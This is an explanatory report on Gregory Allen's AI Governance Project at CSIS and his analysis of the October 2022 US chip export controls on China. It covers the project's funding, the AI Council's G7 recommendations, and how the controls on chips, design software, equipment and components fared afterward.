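# The AI Governance Project at CSIS under Gregory Allen, April 2022 to April 2023

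## What was the AI Governance Project, and how was it set up and paid for?

The AI Governance Project was a small research unit at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, D.C. Gregory C. Allen directed it from April 2022 until April 2023, when CSIS opened a larger AI center, which he also led. His best-known work from that year is on US export controls and the Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons. Export controls require companies to get a government license before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The autonomous weapons policy is a directive, a standing order from the department's leadership that binds all of it.

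CSIS, founded in 1962, describes itself as bipartisan. It had about 200 employees in the autumn of 2023, according to its job notice *Research Assistant* (2023). It takes no policy positions as an institution, so the views in a CSIS report belong to its authors. The project was part of the Strategic Technologies Program, directed by James Andrew Lewis, a CSIS senior vice president. The program studies the social, economic and security problems that new technologies create, according to the internship notice *Intern, Strategic Technologies Program (Fall 2025)*.

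Allen came from the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). Its mission centered on "accelerating the delivery and adoption of AI" across the department, according to the description quoted in *Gregory C. Allen to Serve as Chief of Strategy and Communications* (Stevens, 2019) when he joined. He had earlier led market analysis and competitive strategy at the space company Blue Origin and been an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. He was already writing on AI and security then. CNAS's *Gregory C. Allen* lists a study for the US intelligence community's research agency, and his CNAS report on China's AI strategy appeared before he took the JAIC post.

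Allen rose to director of strategy and policy at the JAIC. CSIS (2022) credited him with overseeing the development and implementation of the department's AI strategy, pushing through policy and personnel reforms to speed up adoption, and developing mechanisms for AI governance and ethics. He also led talks with governments and militaries in Europe and the Indo-Pacific, including China. The source is a press release from his new employer, and it gives no results for any of these efforts. It does show that CSIS was hiring someone who had recently worked on the policies he would now be writing about.

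The same release, of April 14, 2022, announced the project. In it, Allen said that he and his new colleagues would lead an international discussion of how to speed up the "responsible and beneficial adoption" of AI and similar technologies. Although the project was named for governance, he emphasized adoption, which had also been the JAIC's job, and treated rules and safeguards largely as a means to it. The release gave no budget and named no donors or staff other than Allen.

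### Publications and staff

Within eight weeks Allen had published at least three commentaries, all on military AI. The most newsworthy was *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, published by CSIS on May 20, 2022. Allen disclosed that while he was at the JAIC, the Defense Department had twice asked China's military for talks on reducing the risks of military AI. Both times the Chinese side refused to allow the topic on the agenda. The US government had not publicly acknowledged this.

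Allen worried that a Chinese early-warning system that uses AI might wrongly report an American surprise attack, and that China might then start a war in the belief that it was striking back. Even perfectly reliable American systems would not prevent that. Chinese officers and officials had called for dialogue in print. Allen argued that such calls improved China's reputation abroad with no downside, while the United States was already publishing much about its own precautions, so China had little incentive to go further. China's diplomats at the United Nations could not easily stand in for its generals, because the armed forces belong to the Communist Party and the foreign ministry belongs to the government. The disclosure rests on Allen's word, though he was well placed to know. His account of Chinese motives is inference, and he offered no Chinese explanation for the refusals.

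In late May, a second CSIS commentary, *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*, corrected a story about the war. WIRED had reported in March that the maker of the KUB-BLA, a Russian drone that dives into its target and explodes, claimed the drone could identify targets with AI. Allen checked the two company press releases behind the claim. The one on AI image recognition was about drones for industry and farming and never mentioned the KUB-BLA. The one on the KUB-BLA said that target coordinates could come from the drone's camera image, which is also true of weapons whose human operator picks the target on a video screen.

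He added a technical reason for doubt. Image-recognition systems learn from many labeled pictures taken in conditions like those they will work in, and an army has few chances to collect such pictures of enemy equipment before a war. He also thought that a company so keen on publicity would have advertised an AI upgrade. That last point relies only on the lack of an announcement, and the "probably" in the title is about right for the evidence he had. He expected the situation to change if the war went on, because jamming would cut the radio links between drones and their pilots, which would give Russia a reason to leave more of the targeting to the machine. He also expected that Western equipment on the battlefield would let Russia collect the pictures it lacked.

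In *Across Drones, AI, and Space, Commercial Tech Is Flexing Military Muscle* (CSIS, 2022), Allen drew a lesson for the Pentagon from Ukraine's improvised use of commercial technology. Ukrainian forces were destroying vehicles worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or more with a $100 grenade and a $1,000 commercial drone. SpaceX had fended off a Russian cyberattack on its satellites with rapid software updates, while the Pentagon routinely took months or years to update software. Allen concluded that the main obstacles to military use of commercial technology were bureaucratic, such as slow security clearances and companies' lack of access to classified data. His AI example was the weakest. The company Primer had adapted its transcription and translation software to intercepted Russian radio traffic, but would not say whether Ukraine's military was using it.

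Allen published another commentary in early June 2022, on the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive. In October, CSIS published *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, his analysis of new US controls on chip exports. He wrote about the weapons directive again after the Pentagon reissued it in January 2023.

The project's first substantial study of civilian AI rules was Hiroki Habuka's *Japan’s Approach to AI Regulation*, which CSIS published on February 14, 2023. Habuka wrote it with an eye to Japan's turn chairing the G7, the group of seven large advanced democracies. He divided the seven countries into two groups. Canada, France, Germany and Italy were moving toward general laws with heavy penalties, the last three under the European Union's planned AI Act. Japan, the United Kingdom and, for the time being, the United States preferred voluntary guidance and rules for particular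 sectors. He found their goals close enough for cooperation and proposed starting with an easy step, sharing information about AI incidents and good practice. Common standards could come next. Agreements to accept one another's certificates were a more ambitious aim, and he thought it was too early to discuss their details.

The bylines suggest that the project was very small. Allen was the only author of the 2022 commentaries and of the chip report. Habuka was a non-resident fellow, an outside expert with an affiliation. Akhil Thadani co-wrote an April 2023 report with Allen. He was a research associate who had moved from a CSIS project on Asian infrastructure, and his biography by then listed him in both the Strategic Technologies Program and Allen's new center. Of the three, perhaps only Allen worked on the project full time. Interns and program staff may have helped without a byline.

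### The AI Council

On October 26, 2022, CSIS launched a companion to the project, the CSIS AI Council, with 17 members and Allen as executive director (CSIS 2022). Its co-chairs were Julie Sweet, chair and chief executive of the consulting firm Accenture, and Brad Smith, president and vice chair of Microsoft. The other members included the heads of Pfizer, Visa and Sony, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and former officials from Japan, Britain and the United States. CSIS saw the following year as a "critical window" for democracies to make their AI rules compatible, and it promised three white papers with detailed recommendations.

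*Advancing Cooperative AI Governance at the 2023 G7 Summit* (Allen and Thadani 2023) appeared on April 26, 2023, three weeks before the G7 summit in Hiroshima. Its central idea is interoperability, which means that countries keep their own laws but build them from shared definitions and standards, so that a company need not start from scratch in each market. Allen and Thadani compare this to agreeing on a ruler. Governments would agree on how to measure the transparency of an AI system, for example, and each would then decide how much to require.

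Allen and Thadani were most worried about Europe. The EU's draft AI Act left much of its practical content to technical standards from European standards bodies, and in a 2022 strategy the EU had called on those bodies to restrict voting to organizations based in the EU. They feared that international standards bodies might well finish later, after companies had built their products around the European version, and that the world could end up with the AI equivalent of incompatible electrical plugs. They acknowledged that the EU had since softened its position somewhat after talks with the United States.

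They asked the G7 governments for three commitments:

1. Use consistent concepts in AI regulation. This meant a common approach that concentrates on the riskiest uses, and agreed meanings for terms such as "trustworthy," "explainable" and "general-purpose" AI.
2. Develop and adopt technical standards together, with better coordination among national standards bodies, ways for countries to recognize each other's assessments, and more participation by private companies.
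3. Follow common principles of good governance. Rules should depend on the particular use of AI, fit into existing legal frameworks and adapt as the technology changes.

The report's boldest claim is that there is "no inherent trade-off" between reducing AI's risks and speeding its adoption. Allen and Thadani have some support from surveys in which managers said that worries about safety and responsible use held back their plans to adopt AI. Clear rules might ease those worries. But a study they cite to show the cost of complying with foreign regulation seems to be evidence for a trade-off. It found that after Europe's data protection law took effect, about a third of existing apps left Google's app store and the arrival of new ones fell by nearly half. The study measured the effect of one demanding law, so it offers little evidence about the cost of differences between laws.

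AI featured prominently at the G7 meetings that spring, as Habuka reported in CSIS's *The Path to Trustworthy AI*. The Council deserves little credit for putting it on the agenda, since Habuka had written in February that G7 ministers were expected to discuss it.

The other two white papers seem never to have been published. In August 2026, the only publication on CSIS's page for the Council was the press release from the launch. That isn't conclusive, because the page also omits the G7 report, but another white paper from a group that included the leaders of Microsoft and Pfizer would have been hard to miss.

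### Donors and safeguards

The chip report ends by thanking Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organization of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, for its "generous support," but gives no amount. Allen's commentaries on Ukraine and on China's military name no sponsor. The G7 report drew on CSIS's general funds and, according to its acknowledgments, had no direct sponsorship. None of these documents gives a budget for the project as a whole, so it is unclear how much of the first year Schmidt Futures paid for.

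The only published funding figure is for the project's successor, a center named after Romesh Wadhwani, who committed $5 million to it. Wadhwani is a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who has founded and led software and AI companies. He was also on CSIS's board of trustees.

The people and companies involved give some grounds for caution, though there is no known case of interference. Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body with strong views on competition with China, the subject of the report he helped pay for. On the Council, 8 of the 16 members listed in the G7 report led companies. (MIT's president, L. Rafael Reif, was on the original list but not on this one.) Microsoft sells AI and Accenture advises clients on adopting it. The report recommended compatible rules across markets and a larger role for companies in writing standards,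 and both companies stood to gain from these changes.

CSIS's stated safeguards mainly concern who is responsible for the finished text. It describes its research as nonpartisan and nonproprietary, and attributes all views solely to the authors. The Council's members took part as individuals, not as representatives of their organizations, and the G7 report represents a majority consensus that no member had to endorse on every point. These protections are reasonable, and the chip report usefully names its sponsor, but none of this shows whether a donor suggested the topic or saw a draft. Two CSIS researchers wrote the G7 report, but the members affirmed their "broad agreement" with its findings, so it was also a statement that a group of chief executives had been willing to sign.

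### From project to center

CSIS launched the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies on April 3, 2023, with Allen as founding director (CSIS, 2023). The remit expanded beyond AI to include biotechnology, advanced computing and semiconductors, which brought the subject of Allen's chip report formally within the unit's scope. National security also became more prominent. A year earlier Allen had spoken of a global conversation about adoption, whereas the center was to help policymakers understand what fast-changing technologies meant for US security. Allen still listed adoption among the center's aims, along with "robust protections" and "agile governance." He also remained a senior fellow in the Strategic Technologies Program, according to USCC's *Gregory C. Allen* (2023), a biography on the site of a congressional commission on China.

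The larger change was in staff. Allen now had a mandate to recruit, and CSIS planned a board of advisors. In June CSIS (2023) named John Costello the center's deputy director. He had been chief of staff at the White House cyber office and, before that, a deputy assistant secretary for intelligence and security at the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls. New names appeared on the center's publications that summer, and by October it was advertising for a research assistant. CSIS's *Wadhwani AI Center* lists a June 21, 2023, event at which Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, launched his plan for AI legislation.

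CSIS appointed Aalok Mehta, who had worked on AI policy at OpenAI and Google, as the center's director in November 2025 (CSIS, 2025). Allen, by then a senior adviser, announced on *The AI Policy Podcast* in April 2026 that he was leaving CSIS. He now runs Decision Tree Research, a firm he founded to study the geopolitics of strategic technologies.

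## What did Allen argue about the October 2022 chip controls?

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the means to make them. Allen's analysis, *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, which CSIS published a few days later, addressed a puzzle raised by an earlier restriction. News had emerged at the start of September that Nvidia and AMD, the leading American designers of AI chips, now needed licenses to sell their best products to China. Critics expected this to help China's own chip industry in the long run.

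### The September objection

Allen summarized the critics' argument without naming any of them. Chinese designers of AI chips could not win customers because Nvidia's and AMD's chips performed better. With so few customers, they could not spread their costs over many sales or attract the programmers who make a chip more useful to everyone else, so they stayed behind. The critics argued that the September restrictions would break this cycle by sending Nvidia's and AMD's Chinese customers to Chinese suppliers. Companies running AI data centers in China would suffer at first, but Chinese chip designers would finally have the revenue to catch up.

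Nvidia had the most to lose from the controls. Allen cited a Fubon Securities estimate that it made 95 percent of AI chip sales in China. He attributed much of this to CUDA, the platform that programmers use to write software for Nvidia's chips. A customer who gives up Nvidia also gives up CUDA, and has to solve many hard software problems that CUDA solves for free. Customers who could no longer buy Nvidia's best chips had a reason to build an alternative together, which might later compete with Nvidia outside China too. Allen thought fear of this competition partly explained the fall in Nvidia's share price.

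Allen accepted this reasoning but replied that it counted against the September restrictions only if they were the whole policy. New customers bring a chip designer money, but the designer still needs software to design the chip and a factory to make it. The factory needs specialized equipment, and the equipment makers need components. American companies dominated parts of each step. Allen called such steps chokepoints and argued that the October rule exploited four of them at once, so Chinese designers would have plenty of willing customers but no way to supply them with competitive chips.

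This is a good answer to the critics, but it depends on all four controls working. If Chinese companies can get good enough software or equipment elsewhere, the September objection applies again. Allen also wrote that officials had foreseen the problem and added the other controls because of it, but he cited no official or document for that.

### AI chips

The first of Allen's four "chokeholds" was on the chips themselves. Sellers now needed a license to send any chip above a performance threshold to China, and BIS would review applications with a "presumption of denial," meaning officials expect to refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason not to. Allen said this was legally a license requirement but effectively a ban. The requirement covered every buyer in China, even an American company with a data center there.

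Allen defended the breadth of the ban by pointing to military-civil fusion, China's policy of removing the barriers between its civilian industry and its armed forces. The United States had already tried a narrower approach. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centers, including the National University of Defense Technology. Direct sales ended, but the university bought the banned chips through shell companies and used them to build new world-leading supercomputers.

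A ban on particular buyers leaves the rest of the country's market legal, so a front company there can order the same product and pass it on. Under a countrywide ban, a smuggler has to get the chips over the border first. One failure does not prove that every narrower ban would fail, and, as Allen recognized, front companies can also operate abroad. But the Bureau of Industry and Security gave much the same reason in its rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wrote that military-civil fusion made it harder to tell which items were for restricted uses, and that this weakened the existing controls.

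Allen described the threshold as two conditions, and the ban covered only chips that met both. A chip had to perform at least 300 tera (trillion) operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition limited the ban to chips for data centers and supercomputers, where large AI models run on many chips working together. China could still buy powerful chips that work alone, such as those in video game consoles.

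His figure of 300 is a simplification. The Bureau of Industry and Security multiplied a chip's tera operations per second (TOPS) by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on:

**bit length × TOPS ≥ 4,800**

Chips can work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and the formula adjusts for that. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 TOPS at 16 bits, but needs 600 TOPS at 8 bits. If a chip has different scores at different bit lengths, the highest one counts. A chip whose best score came from 400 TOPS at 8 bits would pass Allen's mark but score only 3,200 in the formula. Assistant Secretary of Commerce Thea Kendler was more exact at a public briefing that October, giving the threshold as 300 TOPS "at 16 bits" (*Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, 2022). Manufacturers also advertise higher speeds for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but BIS excluded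 those.

Nvidia's A100, then its most widely used data center chip, narrowly met the threshold for the controls. By Nvidia's specifications, it performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and its links to other chips carry 600 gigabytes per second. In November 2022 Nvidia introduced a version for China, the A800, with the same computing speed but slower links.

| | Threshold | A100 | A800 |
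|---|---|---|---|
| TOPS at 16 bits | 300 | 312 | 312 |
| Bit length × TOPS | 4,800 | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| Transfer rate (gigabytes per second) | 600 | 600 | 400 |
| Above the threshold? | | Yes | No |

The A800 fell outside the chip threshold because it failed only the second condition. Slower links make a large group of chips less efficient, but each A800 could calculate as fast as an A100. The threshold is so close to the A100's specifications that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) probably set it with that chip in mind. BIS revised the controls a year later in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023).

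### Chip design software

The second chokehold Allen described was meant to stop Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips from designing their own. It restricted access to electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use to lay out the billions of transistors on a modern chip. The three leading suppliers, Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor Graphics, had their headquarters and most of their staff in the United States, though the German company Siemens owned Mentor.

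The main legal tool was the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to some goods made abroad. Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip above the threshold and orders it from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for designers around the world. Even if the chip never enters the United States, it is a "direct product" of American software if the designer used certain American software, and TSMC needs a US license to send it to China. The same is true if TSMC makes the chip in a plant that relies on certain American technology. Allen called these two conditions "hooks," and the second is stronger because he believed that every advanced chip factory in the world depended on American equipment. A designer using pirated software, or software bought before the ban, would still need one of those factories to make the chip.

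BIS also applied a tougher version of the rule to 28 organizations on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive US-controlled goods. This version covered a much wider range of foreign-made chips, regardless of their performance. Allen compared it to the earlier US action that had forced HiSilicon, the chip design arm of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, out of the market for several years.

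Allen's account of this chokehold is the least accurate of the four. He concluded that the United States had "blocked China from using the best chip design software" to design high-end chips. That is about right for the 28 organizations, which already needed a license for any US-controlled item, including software, that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally refuse. For other Chinese companies, BIS added a license requirement only for software "specially designed" to develop or produce the restricted chips or certain chipmaking equipment. A general design program, which engineers use for both phone chips and AI chips, does not obviously fit that description. A separate provision could block software for use at China's advanced chip factories, but many chip designers have no factory.

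The foreign direct product rule covers a longer list of software, including a category that normally needs a license only for a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea. So a Chinese company could legally obtain some American design software and still be unable to have a high-end AI chip made with it in Taiwan. Allen's argument still holds after this correction, since he relied mainly on the designer's need for a factory. But the controls restricted the finished chip much more than the software.

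He also overstated the tougher rule's reach when he wrote that Chinese organizations on the Entity List could no longer have any chips made abroad. BIS applied the new provision only to the 28, and the Entity List is much longer. The October rule also left China with access to some advanced foreign chips, as Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics pointed out to Schneider in *US-China Chip War with the Chip Avengers*, a discussion among analysts that October. As he read them, the new foreign direct product provisions covered AI chips and supercomputers, so TSMC could still make ordinary 14-nanometer chips for most Chinese customers.

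### Manufacturing equipment and components

Allen saw one remaining way around the first two controls, though it was expensive and risky. A Chinese company could design a chip at home, with pirated older software if necessary, and have it made in a Chinese factory. The third chokehold was therefore on manufacturing equipment. BIS defined an advanced factory by the chips it makes:

- **Logic chips**, which do the calculating: chips with non-planar transistors, or made with a 16- or 14-nanometer process or a more advanced one. A non-planar transistor rises above the surface of the silicon, as in the common "FinFET" design, whose channel is shaped like a fin.
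- **DRAM**, a computer's working memory: a half-pitch of 18 nanometers or less. Half-pitch is a measure of how tightly the circuits are packed.
- **NAND**, which stores data when the power is off: 128 layers of memory cells or more.

A Chinese-owned factory above any of these thresholds now faced a presumption of denial for every item under US export rules, even older and simpler equipment. Factories in China owned by American or allied companies would get a case-by-case review. BIS also required a license to send any customer in China 11 kinds of equipment for depositing very thin layers of material. Americans also needed a license to help the advanced factories, for example by servicing foreign equipment.

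Allen thought the last restriction was especially hard to evade. Chipmaking equipment needs constant attention from the supplier's engineers, who give advice and make repairs on site, so a factory that had already bought its machines could still be forced to slow down or stop. Allen believed the U.S. government was trying to shut down the 14-nanometer production line at SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, and the most advanced factories of YMTC, which made NAND chips that Apple had considered for iPhones sold in China. But he acknowledged that Chinese companies had been stockpiling equipment and that the effect of this was not yet clear.

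The fourth chokehold was on the components Chinese companies would need to build their own chipmaking equipment if Chinese factories could not buy American machines. Allen considered this the most durable American advantage, because a Chinese equipment industry without US parts would have to reproduce seven decades of accumulated work. He understated the rule, describing it as a restriction on items on the Commerce Control List, the government's list of sensitive goods. Kendler explained that it applied to everything under US export rules, including ordinary goods not on that list. An exporter needed a license for any of these items if it knew the item would be used to develop or produce chipmaking equipment in China.

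Kevin Wolf, a former BIS official, also saw the controls as a chain. In the ChinaTalk interview *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*, he explained that controls had traditionally covered items with a fairly direct military use. The new ones went back several steps, from military systems to advanced computing, to the chips it needs, and to the equipment and software for making those chips.

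Allen's reading of the fourth step also has some official support. In CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), an analyst asked Estevez, who headed BIS, whether the controls might push China to build its own industry. Estevez said that slowing this down was one reason for the restriction on components, and added that he "wouldn't discount Chinese ingenuity." Slowing such an industry is a more modest goal than blocking it altogether, which Allen claimed was the government's aim.

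### What Allen inferred about the administration

Allen concluded that the Biden administration believed three things. The first was that China would spend hundreds of billions of dollars, hack companies and set up networks of front companies to escape its dependence on American technology, so a partial measure would fail. Estevez plainly expected evasion, and the restriction on help from Americans makes most sense if officials were worried about know-how as well as goods.

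Allen's second point was that the American lead would not last without government action. Some critics thought the United States was using up its power over the chip supply chain too early. Allen replied that it was using some of that power to preserve the rest, and he pointed to the $52.7 billion that Congress had recently committed to American chip research and manufacturing. He contrasted the chip controls with that year's controls on Russia, which he thought were intended to cause a recession and inflation.

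National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan had announced the change in thinking in a speech on September 16, three weeks before the rule. He said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale," on which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). For foundational technologies such as advanced chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible." The speech is better evidence for Allen's second conclusion than anything in the rule itself.

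Third, Allen concluded that the administration really believed AI would transform military and economic power. The threshold affected only a small part of the chip market in 2022, but he wrote that the administration intended to keep it fixed as chips elsewhere improved. If the best chips doubled in performance every two years, a country held at the 2022 level would have chips half as good as the best by 2024 and one thirty-second as good by 2032. A threshold that rose with the technology would have kept the gap roughly constant.

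BIS did not promise in the rule to keep the threshold fixed, and it invited comments on whether the scope should change. But Allen's inference gained support on October 27, when Paul Scharre of CNAS asked Estevez whether the limit would move as chips improved, and Estevez replied that he expected "to be standing on that floor." A fixed threshold limits only what China can buy, though, so the gap would grow as Allen described only if the other three chokeholds also kept Chinese companies from making better chips themselves.

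### "Strangling with an intent to kill"

Allen argued that the United States had begun to strangle "large segments of the Chinese technology industry," and was doing so "with an intent to kill." The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), by contrast, said it wanted to limit China's use of advanced computing for military modernization, including nuclear weapons development, and for intelligence and surveillance. BIS called the measures "targeted updates" in its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Kendler said that BIS had kept them narrow to minimize their effect on commerce.

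At the CNAS event, Estevez came close to answering Allen directly, without mentioning him. He said the rule was not about the "economic destruction of China" and the government was not seeking to decouple the two economies. China, he said, could keep making chips at 28 nanometers and above for products such as washing machines and car airbags. When Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment asked whether BIS had weighed the damage to China's civilian economy, Estevez answered that it could be a consideration but national security would override it.

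Officials have good reasons to describe such a policy mildly, so their denials are not conclusive. The thresholds are better evidence, and they somewhat support Allen. Chorzempa pointed out to Schneider that BIS had set them at levels Chinese companies had already reached, and he saw an attempt to "roll back and degrade" existing abilities. Reva Goujon of the Rhodium Group noted in the same discussion that BIS could have set the threshold for logic chips below 10 or even 5 nanometers. That would have held back China's progress without threatening a working 14-nanometer production line.

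"Intent to kill" therefore fairly describes what the rule was meant to do to a few advanced production lines, but it is too strong for "large segments" of an industry. Allen wrote elsewhere in the report that the United States was using its power against "a limited set of Chinese targets," and that this was not yet a policy of decoupling. Estevez's answer to Bateman suggests that officials were willing to accept wider economic damage, not that they sought it.

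The phrase fits the 28 listed organizations least well. Allen called them "chip design and supercomputing firms" and wrote that the rule was designed to put them out of business. The list did include chip designers, such as Phytium and Hygon, but it also included the surveillance camera maker Dahua, the speech recognition company iFlytek and several universities, among them the Harbin Institute of Technology. Losing access to foreign-made chips could seriously harm these organizations' work on advanced computing, but it would not force the universities to close.

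## How well has the chip analysis held up, and did it influence policy?

Allen ended his October 2022 analysis, as published by CSIS, with six gaps in the new controls:

1. Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could still buy advanced AI chips and smuggle them into China.
2. The Commerce Department was too slow to put companies on the Entity List.
3. China might gain leverage over other countries by dominating older kinds of chips.
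4. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was funding open-source chip technology that China could use freely.
5. America's allies had not joined the controls.
6. BIS lacked the money and staff to enforce them.

Most of these turned out to be real problems. Within about a year the government had acted on those that needed a new rule or a diplomatic deal, but it did much less about the one that needed money.

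### Smuggling and enforcement

The October 2022 rule did not cover a Chinese company's data center in a country such as India. Allen imagined Chinese cloud companies ordering 10 percent more chips than they needed at dozens of sites abroad and smuggling the surplus home. BIS closed the legal part of this gap on October 17, 2023, by requiring a license to sell these chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. BIS said in its press release that it did this because of purchases through foreign subsidiaries.

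Smuggling continued anyway. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, a commentary Allen wrote before the 2024 election, cites press reporting on at least eight smuggling networks, each with deals worth more than $100 million. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang told senators he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Allen's list also missed that a Chinese company can, without smuggling, rent computing time on restricted chips in another country and use them over the internet.

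His example of slow listing was Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer whose customers included companies that supplied supercomputers to China's military. He expected the Commerce Department to list it soon, and the department did so in December 2022. Shell companies were a broader and harder problem. Allen (2023), in *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that the Russian and Chinese militaries could sometimes set one up in days, while the United States might take years to uncover its illegal purchases. By Allen's account, another rule change of October 7, 2022, already let the department block exports to any Chinese organization within 60 days. Much of the delay therefore came from finding the shell companies.

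That was a question of resources. In the same testimony, on April 13, 2023, Allen said that BIS analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel, and that the government databases they relied on crashed routinely. He and two CSIS colleagues, Emily Benson and William Reinsch, had studied the agency the previous autumn. They recommended another $44.6 million a year:

- $25 million for better technology and analysts, for five years
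- $18.4 million for enforcement, including 48 new positions
- $1.2 million for secure office space

Allen thought modest spending on technology could make analysts 5 to 10 times more productive, but he didn't show how he got that figure. In 2024 BIS still had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million for all its work, of which chips were a small part. Allen called this "grossly inadequate."

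### Older chips and open-source tools

China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity had grown from 9 percent in 2011 to 16 percent in 2021, mostly in older technology. Allen warned that the controls might lead China to concentrate on older chips. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that Chinese companies had made this shift, turning from a rush toward the most advanced chips to seeking self-sufficiency and global leadership in older ones.

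He thought China would probably have expanded its capacity massively whatever the United States did, but he also said the controls had moved more of the demand for older equipment to China. If so, the policy he supported made this gap somewhat worse.

The warning about DARPA was the weakest of the six. Allen acknowledged that public descriptions of its programs were too vague to show whether they would help China. He did have evidence of Chinese interest, since the city of Shenzhen was subsidizing organizations that bought open-source or Chinese alternatives to American chip design software. He did not return to DARPA's chip programs in his 2023 or 2025 testimony.

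### Allies

Allen followed up most closely on the absence of allies from the U.S. export controls. He and Benson explained the danger in *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, which CSIS published on March 1, 2023. On its own, China would probably have needed decades to replace the American equipment it could no longer buy, but with Dutch or Japanese help it might have needed only a year or two. Dutch and Japanese companies had mostly avoided competing with American ones in these products because development cost billions of dollars and they were likely to win only a small share of the market. A Chinese market without American competitors could have made the investment worthwhile.

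The Netherlands and Japan also controlled a chokepoint in lithography, the use of light to print circuit patterns on silicon. In 2019 their companies sold more than 99 percent of the main lithography machines. In late January 2023 the two governments reached an understanding with the United States. None of the three published the terms, so Allen and Benson tried to work them out.

Allen and Benson considered five types of lithography, from extreme ultraviolet (EUV), the most advanced, to a type already common in the 1980s. The Dutch had refused licenses for EUV machines since 2019, so those were clearly restricted. The next most advanced type, argon fluoride immersion, can also produce chips at the 16-nanometer level, where the American restrictions began. For this reason, a federal commission on AI had recommended in 2021 that the three countries restrict both types. Allen and Benson concluded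 that the new restrictions probably covered immersion machines but not the less advanced types.

Events partly bore them out. The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China’s Access* had reported, citing one person familiar with the deal, that it covered at least some deep ultraviolet machines, the family that includes immersion machines. The Dutch trade minister announced new license requirements on March 8. Clarke's *Japan adds to chipmaking equipment export restrictions* reported that Japan followed on March 31 with plans covering 23 types of equipment. Japan's rules took effect on July 23. But CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* noted that Japan said its package was different and that it was not aligning itself with the American measures.

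Allen and Benson had written prematurely that the American gamble "paid off." In October 2023, the United States introduced a new standard for American content in foreign equipment. Allen told The Wire China in December that the standard effectively blocked Dutch sales of immersion machines. The standard would hardly have been necessary if the January understanding had already stopped those sales. Allen also said that South Korea, an important source of spare parts, still needed to join.

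Allen's April 2023 testimony listed cooperation with allies as a fifth element of the October 7 controls, alongside the four chokeholds. That was generous to the original policy, because the United States had imposed the rule alone and the cooperation came months later.

### SMIC, YMTC and Huawei's phone

Allen's boldest prediction was that SMIC's 14-nanometer line and YMTC's most advanced memory factories might have to slow down or stop without American parts and service.

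In 2023, during a visit to China by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Huawei released the Mate 60, a phone with a 7-nanometer chip made by SMIC. Allen told The Wire China that SMIC had been able to make 7-nanometer chips since July 2022 and had the equipment in place before the controls. His October 2022 report had judged SMIC by its mass production at 14 nanometers and did not mention its 7-nanometer chips. The phone did show that SMIC had kept its factory open, and even made progress, during a year without authorized American service. Allen said this "really challenged" the assumption behind the policy, although Estevez had recently repeated his confidence that the lack of parts would eventually have an effect.

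In December 2025, Allen reported a more favorable result, saying that SMIC had been stuck at 7 nanometers for years. But he attributed this to the first Trump administration's success in keeping EUV machines out of China, and SMIC had ordered one as early as April 2018. The October 2022 rule deserves little credit for this limit, which already existed. The rule may have made it harder for SMIC to add capacity, and Allen expected the 2023 restrictions on immersion machines to do the same.

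The evidence on YMTC is better but limited. Allen told the senators that export controls had "meaningfully reversed progress" in making NAND memory. He gave no production figures and said the setbacks might not last.

Allen's claim that Chinese equipment makers would be "starting from scratch" has held up poorly. In the 2023 interview, he described them copying foreign machines millimeter for millimeter and buying parts directly from the foreign suppliers of American equipment companies. AMEC, a Chinese company, claimed it would be able to supply all the machines for deposition and etching, two major steps in making memory chips. Allen thought this would take years rather than decades. He still expected EUV lithography to take China a decade or more.

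### The 2023 revision and Chinese AI

A second reason BIS revised the controls in October 2023 was that Nvidia was selling China the A800 and a newer chip, the H800, whose slower links kept them under the 2022 threshold. BIS found that such chips gave "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a March 2025 paper that Allen co-wrote. The new rule dropped the link-speed test, so a chip could be restricted for its processing power alone. It also added a measure of processing power per square millimeter of silicon, which made it harder to get around the limit by combining many small chips. BIS would review a middle range of chips case by case.

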